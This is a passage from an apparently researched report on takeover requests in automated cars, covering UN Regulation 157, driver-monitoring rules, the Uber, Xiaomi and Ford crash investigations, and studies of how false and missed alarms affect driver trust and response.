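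The car must also keep checking that a driver is available to take over. It must have detected at least two separate signs of an available driver in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of a control. If it hasn't, it must warn the driver at once, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep could therefore go 45 seconds before the demand and 55 seconds before the car begins to stop. The car is still driving itself during that time, which makes the delay less alarming. However, the check shows only that the driver is awake and in the seat, which is just part of being ready. Someone engrossed in a film can pass it by blinking and shifting in the seat.

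After the demand, events follow a set order.

| Time after the demand | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Show a picture of hands on a steering wheel, with a sound, a vibration or both; shut off films, games and other non-driving content on its own screens; keep driving |
| By 4 seconds | Escalate the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary |
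| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, start a minimal risk manoeuvre, switch on the hazard lights and make the warning more urgent |
| During the manoeuvre | Aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², apart from brief jolts to rouse the driver |
| Once stopped | Switch the system off, keep the hazard lights on, and block the system until the driver restarts the car |

Shutting off the film removes a distraction and signals to the driver that something has changed. But the requirement covers only the car's own displays, so a driver holding a phone or magazine still has to put it down.

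The driver can end the demand in several ways. One is to take hold of the wheel, but the automation then switches off only after confirming that the driver is attentive. This rule is the closest to Pipkorn's suggestion, though it is looser, since a look in a rear-view mirror satisfies it. The driver can also steer against the system, press a pedal while holding the wheel, or use the off switch. The force needed to override the steering depends partly on whether the driver is attentive. The rules for the pedals and the off switch cover where the driver's hands are, not where the driver is looking, so someone can still take control without having looked at the road, as a few drivers in Pipkorn's study did.

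Once the system is off, the car must not switch automatically to an assistance mode that keeps steering or controlling speed. Such a switch could leave the driver unsure who is driving. The car may, however, gradually reduce its steering support while the driver gets used to the wheel.

### Sudden hazards and failures

The ten seconds in Regulation 157 are the shortest time the car must wait after a takeover request before it starts to stop. They don't guarantee that the driver has ten seconds before the car reaches a hazard. A car approved for 100 km/h has to detect objects only up to 90 metres ahead, a distance it covers in 3.2 seconds at that speed. If it first detected the cones in the roadworks example at that range, no takeover request could give the driver ten seconds before the car reached them.

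To deal with this, the regulation requires the car to be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or before a blocked lane. In the original example, the car detected the cones from 280 metres. If it braked at 5 m/s², it would have to start slowing about seven seconds after the request, whether or not the driver had responded.

If braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent a collision, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or swerving. It may delay giving up control until the danger has passed, and it may weaken or ignore a driver's input that would itself cause a crash. The regulation is most specific about vehicles that cut in. If another vehicle moves into the lane at a steady, lower speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid hitting it whenever

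time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² would only just remove the difference in speed, and the second allows for a short delay. For a vehicle travelling 36 km/h slower, v is 10 and the limit is about 1.2 seconds. Very few drivers in the takeover experiments could have put down a book and braked in that time, so the task has to stay with the car.

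Severe failures are the main exception. If the car loses power, its brakes fail or a tyre suddenly loses pressure, it may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre at once. The car may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements, so it only has to aim for a safe transfer of control to the driver. These failures should be rare, but they leave a distracted driver with no guaranteed warning time and a car that may be hard to control.

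Every approved car must record each transition demand and its cause, how the driver switched the system off, and any minimal risk manoeuvre. Researchers could use these records to find out how often drivers fail to respond at all in everyday use, which simulator studies can't show. The records are less useful for measuring response times, because their timestamps only have to be accurate to within a second. Access to them depends on national law.

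### Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot

Two German carmakers sold Level 3 systems. Mercedes-Benz offered Drive Pilot in the S-Class and the electric EQS for motorways, first at up to 60 km/h and later at up to 95 km/h. At the higher speed, the car had to follow another vehicle in the right-hand lane. BMW introduced Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series in 2024. It worked in motorway traffic moving at up to 60 km/h, including in the dark. Drivers using either system could read emails or watch a film on the car's screen, but they had to stay awake and ready to take over.

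BMW and Mercedes dropped their Level 3 systems from their updated models in early 2026. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, which draws on a report in the trade paper *Automobilwoche*, the technology was expensive and useful in too few situations. BMW's system needed costly lidar (laser) sensors, added €6,000 to the car's price and did not work at normal motorway speeds. Its replacement is a Level 2 assistant that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h as long as they watch the road. BMW charges €1,450 for it in the iX3. Mercedes also moved to a Level 2 system, which assists the driver from door to door.

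None of these reasons involves drivers failing to take over safely, so the withdrawals are poor evidence that Level 3 failed because nobody solved the handback. A good safety record wouldn't prove that the handback worked either, because few people bought the systems and those who did used them only in limited conditions.

The need for a handback may still have contributed indirectly. Regulation 157 requires the car to cope alone for at least ten seconds, deal with sudden hazards and bring itself to a stop, which takes good sensors and careful engineering. The buyer pays for that equipment but still can't sleep or sit in the back. Someone who mainly wants a less tiring motorway journey is likely to prefer a cheaper system that works at 130 km/h, even though supervising automation has its own dangers.

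Higher speeds would remove one of these drawbacks. At 130 km/h, a driver could read for most of a long journey and not only in traffic jams. The car's sensors would need a forward range of at least 150 metres, compared with 46 metres at 60 km/h, and the car would have to be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. Mercedes had aimed to reach 130 km/h by the end of the decade, but electrive describes the company's Level 3 programme as paused.

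### The argument for skipping Level 3

Some developers decided long before these withdrawals that Level 3 was a mistake. The best known is Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. In the early 2010s Google lent employees cars that drove themselves on motorways, on condition that they watched the road. Cameras inside the cars recorded people using their phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, sleeping. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that drivers found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. The company chose to build cars that never needed a passenger to drive.

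This was a test of supervised automation, since the employees had agreed to keep watching. A car that meets Regulation 157 would have detected the sleeping driver within a minute. The employees' behaviour still shows how quickly people come to trust a system that works well, and a Level 3 driver is allowed from the start to look away.

A better argument for skipping Level 3 than those employees' behavior is that a car that can handle emergencies and stop safely without help already does the hardest part of what a driverless car must do. Keeping a person in reserve adds a new risk, because the car may give control to someone who has just looked up from a film and would have been safer as a passenger. On this view, the developer should spend the money on making the car able to finish the journey, or at least find a good place to stop.

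Supporters of Level 3 can reply that a long warning and an automatic stop make the driver's response much less critical. In the illustrative population described earlier, 2,700 requests in a million would go unanswered for more than ten seconds. If the automation switched off at that point, each would leave a car with nobody in control, but under Regulation 157 the car would slow down and stop. The driver is then usually needed only to keep the journey going, and a slow response mainly causes delay. The test-track results also suggest that people manage well when the request comes before the hazard.

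The reply is convincing about slow drivers, though a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard to others. It is much less convincing about drivers who respond quickly and badly, because the automatic stop protects only people who do nothing. If a driver grabs the wheel after two seconds and steers into the next lane, the automation stops helping and is no longer responsible. Level 3 is defensible if the car makes it hard to take over without looking, and Regulation 157 only partly ensures that.

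Going straight to driverless cars still leaves people in the system. Many of the handbacks go to remote staff instead, with the advantage that the car can often wait for them.

### Whether the driver has to watch without being asked

A driver in reserve might notice trouble that the car has missed, and legal systems disagree about whether that driver must then act. SAE International expects the fallback user to respond to obvious failures, such as a tyre blow-out, as well as to requests to take over. German law also requires drivers to take over when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission rejected such a duty in their joint report on automated vehicles. They concluded that the person in the driving seat need not monitor the road or respond without a transition demand. They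 also concluded that a demand must give a clear signal to more than one sense and leave enough time to regain situation awareness.

The disagreement matters most when the car fails without alerting the driver. If drivers must act on obvious signs, a court can ask after a crash why they didn't look up, and careful drivers will feel they have to keep checking the road. If they have no such duty, the manufacturer has to make sure the car detects its own failures. The second rule fits better with what buyers of a Level 3 car are told they may do, and it makes the manufacturer responsible for detection, which it is able to improve.

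National laws also divide liability differently. *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary of legal terms, describes how Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the car drives while the system is engaged. A company answers to the regulator for the car's behaviour instead, though the full scheme is not yet in operation. French law relieves drivers of specified responsibilities during automated driving, provided they take over when required. In South Korea, drivers must respond promptly to a request to take over. China's standards treat fallback users as drivers as soon as they do any of the driving.

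Drivers may not behave as these laws assume. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues took professional driving assessors from the Dutch licensing authority through real traffic jams in November 2024. Each assessor sat behind a partition in the back of a Renault Espace, with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead. A hidden professional driver imitated a Level 3 system limited to 60 km/h. An experimenter issued takeover requests, orange for non-urgent and red for urgent, and the assessors took control by pressing two buttons on the wheel while saying aloud what they were thinking.

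The analysis covered eight assessors, who received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests. They also took over 43 times without being asked, for instance to keep up with traffic when the car left a large gap ahead. Their comments suggested that they kept checking mirrors and neighbouring lanes to know how much room they would have if they needed to take over. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that using a Level 3 system safely requires active monitoring, which blurs the line between Level 2 and Level 3. They suggest that examiners judge how well drivers anticipate conflicts as well as how they respond to requests.

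That conclusion goes too far. The researchers had told the assessors that their main task was to monitor the system and to take over whenever they thought it necessary, so we would expect them to monitor it. Thinking aloud about the traffic would also have kept their attention on it. The assessors judge driving for a living, and they had no film or book to distract them. The study describes well what expert drivers want to know before a takeover, but it can't show that ordinary owners would keep watching, or that drivers who look away are unsafe when the car gives them enough warning.

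The unprompted takeovers are the more useful finding because a system can be safe and still drive so cautiously that its user keeps stepping in. Each intervention is a handback without a takeover request to prepare the driver.

### The 2026 regulation on automated driving systems

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules approved a broader set of regulations, covering both cars that need a fallback user and cars that don't. They set common safety requirements and a shared method for checking that vehicles meet them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from a vehicle-security company, adds that an automated system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver within its operating conditions. The regulations consist of two parallel texts. One is a global technical regulation, which has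 no direct effect until countries write it into their own law. The other, Regulation 185, would let countries recognise each other's approvals. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object to Regulation 185, so it can't be in force before the end of January 2027. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object.

The new rules require the fallback user to be inside the vehicle, so a remote operator can't fill the role. Before the automation finishes switching off, the user must be correctly seated, able to take over and touching the steering control. The car must check that the user is ready and, if the user doesn't respond, bring itself to a safer state, as AUTOCRYPT explains.

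The rules also concern where the user is looking. Working papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, refer to a gaze directed at "the driving task relevant area". Draft guidance divides this area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. Under this guidance, a look at one zone may be enough in some situations but not in others. Including the instrument display is questionable. Pipkorn's drivers usually looked there first because the request appeared there. If a car accepted that glance alone, the check would confirm that the driver had read the message, but not that the driver had seen the traffic.

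Regulation 157 relies on fixed numbers, such as four and ten seconds, much more than the new draft global text does. The draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements, as Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) points out. Instead, a manufacturer must present a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, and keep monitoring its cars after they are sold. The meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* describe this as a deliberate move away from strict pass/fail tests.

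This could produce better handbacks, because a manufacturer could justify a longer warning for a driver who is holding something or for a complicated junction. It also makes the outcome depend heavily on how rigorously assessors question the evidence. A European Commission proposal for the guidance would help by advising manufacturers to test people who reflect the range of likely users, not only engineers, and encouraging them to justify the number of participants with calculations. A carmaker that followed this advice would struggle to defend a warning time based on tests of 20 alert volunteers.

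The working group has deferred some of its work on the handback. Its list of existing provisions that need amendment or improvement includes those on switching off automated driving and on moving from automated driving to driver assistance.

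## Crashes after a late warning or none

Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to give the driver early notice to take over and to keep control until the driver responds. People who supervise automation, such as the owner of a Level 2 car or the paid operator of a test vehicle, have no such protection. They have to notice trouble themselves, and the car may warn them too late or not at all.

### Tempe: an alert 0.2 seconds before impact

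On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own automated driving system to a Volvo SUV, and one operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from vehicle data and cabin video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

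| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.5 | The software places an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It places a bicycle fully in the car's path; a one-second pause on braking begins, with no alert |
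| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane, when she was walking across the road.

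Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause applied when avoiding a collision would take very hard or abrupt braking, and it gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. But the operator got no signal that it had begun. If braking within the system's limits still could not prevent the collision after the pause, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, so Uber relied most on the operator in these emergencies.

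The operator turned the wheel 0.18 seconds after the alert, too soon to be responding to the sound. She was probably reacting to what she saw when she looked up. A takeover request when the system first detected Herzberg could have given her time to stop. In Gold's study, distracted drivers given five seconds' warning first acted after about two seconds, and a car braking at 7 m/s² from 44 mph stops in under three. The system issued no request because it had predicted Herzberg's path incorrectly.

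About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator had taken control three seconds after the system clearly signalled that it was disengaging. She did much worse at supervising the system, looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads and 23 times in the last three minutes.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its failure to guard against complacency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one, Fortune (2019) reported. It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20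 versions of Herzberg's movements with its systems on, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

### Anhui: two to four seconds

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on an expressway in Anhui, China, killing three people. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 system. Roadworks had closed its lane and diverted traffic to the opposite carriageway. The times below come from Xiaomi's log, as reported in Shine's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* and by Carscoops.

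| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The system comes on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Alert for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead; the car starts to slow |
| One second later | The driver takes over, steers 22 degrees left and brakes at 31% |
| Two seconds later | The driver steers slightly right and brakes at 38% |

The warning came two to four seconds before the collision, according to Global Times, and the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h.

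The driver took over much faster than the 2.7-second average in the pooled experiments. Whether anyone could have stopped the car in time depends on the exact interval between the warning and the crash, which is unclear from the log. A driver who reacts after one second and then brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, needs about 97 metres to stop from 116 km/h. The car travelled roughly 60 metres after the warning if the interval was two seconds, and 120 metres if it was four. It slowed by only 19 km/h, so its average braking was fairly gentle.

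Gizmochina (2025) reported that automatic emergency braking did not activate because Xiaomi's system did not support this kind of obstacle. All these details come from the company, which had given its data to the police. The late warning may not explain the deaths, since the car caught fire and people who identified themselves as the victims' relatives said its doors had locked.

### Late requests, silent failures and the limits of watching

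The SU7's driver received a late request, a warning about a real hazard that comes too late for the driver to deal with it. In a silent failure, the system gives no warning. The Tempe alert was technically a late request, but nobody can react in 0.2 seconds, so for the operator it was a silent failure.

Late warnings and silent failures need different remedies. Better sensors, lower speeds or map data showing the roadworks could turn a late request into a timely one. When the automation fails silently, only the supervisor or a second system can catch what it missed. In both cases a driver who is already watching the road has an advantage, but watching for hours is hard. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring applied to people who were trying to stay alert, and drivers have good reason to relax when the automation almost never fails.

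Rarity also affects whether people notice a hazard when they look. In a laboratory study that the NTSB cites, people briefly viewed road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard, and missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. Brief viewing is harder than continuous driving, but it resembles glancing up from a screen.

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether keeping drivers' eyes on the road would solve the problem. They ran the three test-track experiments mentioned earlier, with 106 drivers in all. After half an hour of supervising reliable automation, 28% of 76 drivers hit an object they were looking at. Some drivers received reminders to supervise, which kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers also explicitly told drivers about the system's limits and the drivers' own responsibilities.

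Neither the reminders nor the instructions prevented these crashes, and Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had expected the car to deal with the object. With 76 drivers, the true crash rate for this scenario could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%, and the staged hazard is weak evidence of how often such crashes happen on real roads. The experiment is still strong evidence against treating a driver's gaze as proof of readiness. Most of the drivers avoided the object, so supervision has some value, but more than a quarter crashed, which makes it a poor final safeguard.

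### Ford's BlueCruise and the two stationary Teslas

The NTSB found silent failures on public roads in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), its final report on two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds, but neither the Mustang nor its driver braked.

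In the last five seconds, the Ford driver looked mostly at the central screen, where he had been following directions to a charging station. He looked at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds each. The monitoring camera's software still rated him as attentive, because even a 0.2-second look at the road reset its distraction timer. It had given him two alerts about his gaze in the previous half-minute, but neither warned him about the Honda.

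A week later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E killed two people when it hit a stopped car at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated this phone position, the camera system classified a driver looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen. The car requested a collision warning no more than 0.2 seconds before impact, and the NTSB could not establish whether the driver received it. Alcohol and speeding make this crash weaker evidence about supervision than the San Antonio crash.

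Both Fords were also going too fast for their cruise control to brake for a stationary vehicle. Ford had designed it so that above 65 mph it ignored vehicles that its sensors had never registered as moving, to prevent sudden braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system but did not mention this limit. Ford did not expect the separate emergency braking system to react reliably in such conditions either.

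The NTSB has finished both investigations and sent its recommendations to the US transport secretary in April 2026. The Philadelphia driver faced charges of homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had no trial date as of March, according to Newsday.

Much less is known about two crashes in October 2025. One Tesla Model 3 stopped in a live motorway lane in Florida and another in Arizona, and other vehicles hit both from behind (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). Both Tesla drivers died. In its reports to the US regulator, Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was engaged but blacked out the crash narratives and software versions as confidential. As of early September 2026, the public record did not show why the cars had stopped. They might have braked because of a fault or because the driver had stopped responding. These would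 be very different failures, so the crashes can't support a conclusion about handbacks until investigators establish which it was.

These cases can't show whether Level 2 driving is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because they give no crash rate for either. Better records would help, but US rules do not require cars to store data on whether a Level 2 system was in use. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum.

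### Rules for monitoring drivers

Since July 2026, all new cars in Europe have had to warn distracted drivers. Euro NCAP, a safety-rating programme, sets stricter conditions for its top ratings. The NTSB compared the system in the two Fords with those conditions.

| Driver's behaviour | 2022 Ford Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
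| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Detected at 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Classed as looking ahead | Must be detected |

The Ford driver in San Antonio looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so a system that met the Euro NCAP criteria should have detected the pattern. Such a system might still not have saved the Honda driver, because the Ford driver returned to his screen after both alerts he received.

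The NTSB, which can't impose changes itself, recommended that the US road safety regulator require similar monitoring in all new Level 2 cars and that Ford improve its own. It also recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and restrict speeding.

China has gone further by setting a mandatory national standard for Level 2 systems, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025) links the tighter rules to the Anhui crash. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the standard covers single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-assisted systems, and sets requirements for data recording, the interface with the driver and user training. China Daily reported that the April draft required drivers to stay actively engaged and added measures against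 misuse. According to Hunan Today's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), 70% of new passenger cars in China now have such systems.

### Whether the driver can meet the duty

Makers of Level 2 systems hold that the driver is responsible throughout. Ford's manual tells owners to keep their eyes on the road at all times. After the NTSB's findings, the company pointed out in a statement carried by KVIA that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The NTSB also put the driver's failure first in its account of each crash. The makers' position has force, because the Philadelphia driver chose to drink and the Tempe operator was being paid to watch the road.

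But a driver can be at fault even when the design makes that fault predictable. Hands-free steering removes most of what a driver does, and when automation is reliable, drivers come to expect that nothing will go wrong. The San Antonio driver had driven his car for more than 11,000 miles and knew it well, so better instructions alone would probably not have helped him, just as they failed to help many of the drivers in Victor's study. The makers are right that a driver who looks away has broken the rules, but it doesn't follow that the rules make the system safe.

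Some designs make supervision less demanding. The NTSB cites research in which systems that let drivers share the steering centred the car less precisely but kept drivers more involved. De Winter and co-workers propose reversing the roles, so that the person drives and the automation intervenes only when an eye-tracking camera detects distraction. A person who is already driving doesn't have to take over, but loses the main convenience of Level 2 systems.

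## False and unnecessary takeover requests

Uber's one-second pause on braking and Ford's decision to make its cruise control ignore stationary vehicles at high speed both reduced needless braking, but they also made the cars more likely to respond too late to a real hazard, or not at all. Designers of takeover requests face the same trade-off, because if a car issues a request at the slightest uncertainty, most of its requests will be unnecessary.

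A false request occurs without any hazard, as when a sensor reports an obstacle on an empty road. An unnecessary request has a real trigger that the driver judges harmless, such as a parked car that edges out and then stops. Both are false alarms in signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of alarms, but drivers treat them quite differently.

### Why most requests can be false

In signal detection terms, the car's software scores each stretch of road for how dangerous it looks and issues a takeover request if the score passes a threshold. Some safe stretches score higher than some hazardous ones, so no threshold separates them perfectly. A lower threshold catches more hazards but also produces more false requests. Only better sensors or software can reduce missed hazards and false requests at the same time.

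Suppose 1 stretch of road in 200 needs a takeover, and the system requests one on 99% of those stretches and on 2% of the others. Over 200,000 stretches, it makes 990 necessary requests (99% of 1,000) and 3,980 false ones (2% of 199,000). Only about one in five of its 4,970 requests is necessary.

The table shows what happens if engineers move the threshold without improving the detector, assuming that the scores for safe and hazardous stretches follow bell curves with the same spread.

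| Threshold | Hazards missed | False requests | Share of requests that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 67 | 398 | 70% |
| As in the example | 10 | 3,980 | 20% |
| Lower | 1 | 19,600 | 5% |

Few requests are real, mainly because hazards are rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba made this point about collision warnings in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997). If only 1 stretch in 2,000 needed a takeover, the detector in the example would be right about once in 40 requests. So if a carmaker enables its cars to handle more situations alone, drivers will have less reason to believe the remaining requests unless the carmaker also improves the detector.

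Long time budgets help drivers take over well, but they also lead to more unnecessary requests. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes the same trade-off for collision warnings: an earlier alert gives the driver more time, but the hazard is more likely to have gone by the time the car gets there.

The best threshold depends on how bad a missed hazard is compared with a needless request. Of the three in the table, the middle one is best if a missed hazard is as bad as about 60 to 1,700 needless requests, and the lowest is best above that range. Since a missed hazard can kill someone, the calculation seems to favour asking too often. But it treats every request as a separate event, and a driver who has had twenty false requests may respond slowly to the next real one. The same worry applies to remote assistants facing a surge of requests from Waymo's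 driverless cars, and to people who approve an AI agent's actions one prompt after another.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not acting when it is silent. The driver of a Level 3 car complies by taking the wheel when the chime sounds, and relies on the chime by continuing to read when it doesn't.

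In the usual account, false alarms reduce compliance, because people learn that the alarm often means nothing (the "cry wolf" effect). Misses reduce reliance, because silence no longer means that all is well. Less reliance can be useful in a Level 2 car, where the maker wants drivers to keep checking the road, but it is a drawback in a Level 3 car, which is sold on the promise that they don't have to.

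Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms can harm both compliance and reliance. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while checking a hard-to-read gauge for faults. Some had no help with the gauge. Others had a voice alert that was always right, one that added 32 false alarms to 40 correct alerts, or one that missed 32 of 40 faults. When an alert was correct, people responded in 0.41 seconds with the perfect alert, 0.37 seconds with the one that missed faults, and 1.69 seconds with the one that gave false alarms. People with no alert took 0.91 seconds.

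The aid that gave false alarms never missed a fault, so the group using it could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alert was silent. They evidently kept checking it, because even during silent periods they followed the target less accurately than people with the perfect aid. Dixon and his co-workers suggest that people can overlook a miss but notice a false alarm at once and come to regard the whole system as unreliable.

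Other evidence supports the simpler account. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2017), Chancey, Bliss and colleagues had 88 people do a simulated flight task with a signalling system that was right 90% or 60% of the time. False alarms affected only compliance, and misses affected only reliance. False alarms therefore reduced compliance in both experiments, but the results differ on whether they also reduce reliance.

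### Alarms with a cause the driver can see

The cause of an alarm also matters. Lees and Lee (2007) showed this in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems*, a study of 64 people driving a simulator by hand. During a 27-minute drive, each driver met 12 harmless events and five dangerous ones. One group had no warnings, and another had warnings only for the dangerous events. A third group also had a warning at every harmless event, for instance when a parking car straightened up. The fourth group also had 12 extra warnings, but these came 100 metres before or after the harmless events, so they seemed random.

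Drivers braked at 82% of the unnecessary alarms and 35% of the false ones. Part of that gap exists because people brake for a car that edges towards them even without an alarm. But drivers who got unnecessary alarms braked at the harmless events more often than drivers who got no alarm at the same events.

In four of the dangerous events, all three systems gave the same correct warning. Drivers used to unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group. Those used to false alarms slowed down less and swerved more, much like drivers who had no warning system. But the groups responded alike when a car suddenly pulled out at the end of the drive.

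Trust averaged 3.8 out of 5 with unnecessary alarms, 3.3 with the accurate system and 2.5 with false alarms. Lees and Lee concluded that unnecessary alarms raised both trust and compliance, while false alarms lowered both. The evidence is good for the gain in compliance and the damage from false alarms, but weaker for the gain in trust, because Lees and Lee also describe trust in the accurate system and in the one with unnecessary alarms as similar. The unnecessary alarms may also have worked partly as training, since the dangerous events were more severe versions of the harmless ones.

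Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum (2016), in *Cooperative warning systems*, found a similar pattern with 80 drivers. False alarms that came with a sound reduced compliance, but unnecessary alarms did not. Repetition may change how drivers respond to unnecessary alarms. In simulator experiments that Kaß (2019) reports in *Unnecessary Alarms in Driving*, drivers reacted less strongly to these alarms the more of them they experienced, although they accepted the system as a whole just as well. Kaß also reports that about half of all collision alarms in studies of everyday driving were unnecessary.

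All these people were driving, so they could usually see what had set off the alarm. Someone reading in a Level 3 car may look up after the cause has gone, and then might not be able to tell an unnecessary request from a false one.

### False and missed requests in automated driving

In automated driving, misses usually damage trust more than false requests do. Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans' Trust in (Semi)Autonomous Vehicles*, gave 80 people a visual search task in a simulated self-driving car. Each drive had 12 events, and depending on the group, the car made no errors, four false alarms, four misses, or two of each. Trust at the end was clearly lower after misses than after false alarms. Participants lost points if they took over too late and the emergency brakes came on, so a miss could be worse for them than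 an interruption.

Even frequent false requests may have little effect on trust. Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, analysed data from 59 students who played Tetris between eight takeover events. For one group, four of the eight requests were false, and for another, the car gave no request at four of the eight hazards. Trust averaged 7.97 out of 10 without errors, 7.70 with false requests and 5.60 with missed requests, and the first two figures did not differ significantly. But the researchers had told participants which kind of error to expect, which probably reduced its effect. The groups, of 16 to 22 people each, could also have been too small to detect a modest loss of trust.

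Low compliance can reflect good judgement. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust in Human-Vehicle Collaboration*, had 30 people ride towards a foggy junction 16 times. Each time, the car advised braking or driving on, and the person had seven seconds to choose. Depending on the group, the advice was correct 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, and people followed it 100%, 76% and 52% of the time respectively. They chose correctly in 98% of trials, so they were mostly accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. People with less reliable systems trusted them less but rated their own awareness of the situation higher.

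That experiment's comparison of error types is much less useful. Li and colleagues labelled junctions as "false alarm" or "miss" events even when the advice was correct, and the group with the perfect system never encountered an error. Trust was slightly higher in the "false alarm" events (3.57 against 3.46 out of 5), but the difference may be due to the scenes rather than the errors.

Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, measured how quickly people respond to the next real request after an error, which trust ratings don't show. Sixty people each took six simulated drives with 15 events each. The system was right 93%, 80% or 60% of the time, making one to six errors per drive, either all false requests or all misses. After a miss, people took about 0.41 seconds longer to respond at the next takeover. After a false request,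 they were about 0.14 seconds quicker, a difference that could easily be chance.

The usual account predicts nearly the opposite, since false requests should slow the next response and misses should not. Chen and Liu blame the misses for higher mental load and lasting scepticism about the alerts. A driver who has just dodged an unannounced obstacle might also want to look around before obeying the next request, but the experiment can't show which explanation is right. The delay at the missed hazard itself was larger, with people responding 0.65 seconds later on average than they did to a hazard with a request. For distracted drivers using the most reliable version, the gap was 1.57 seconds.

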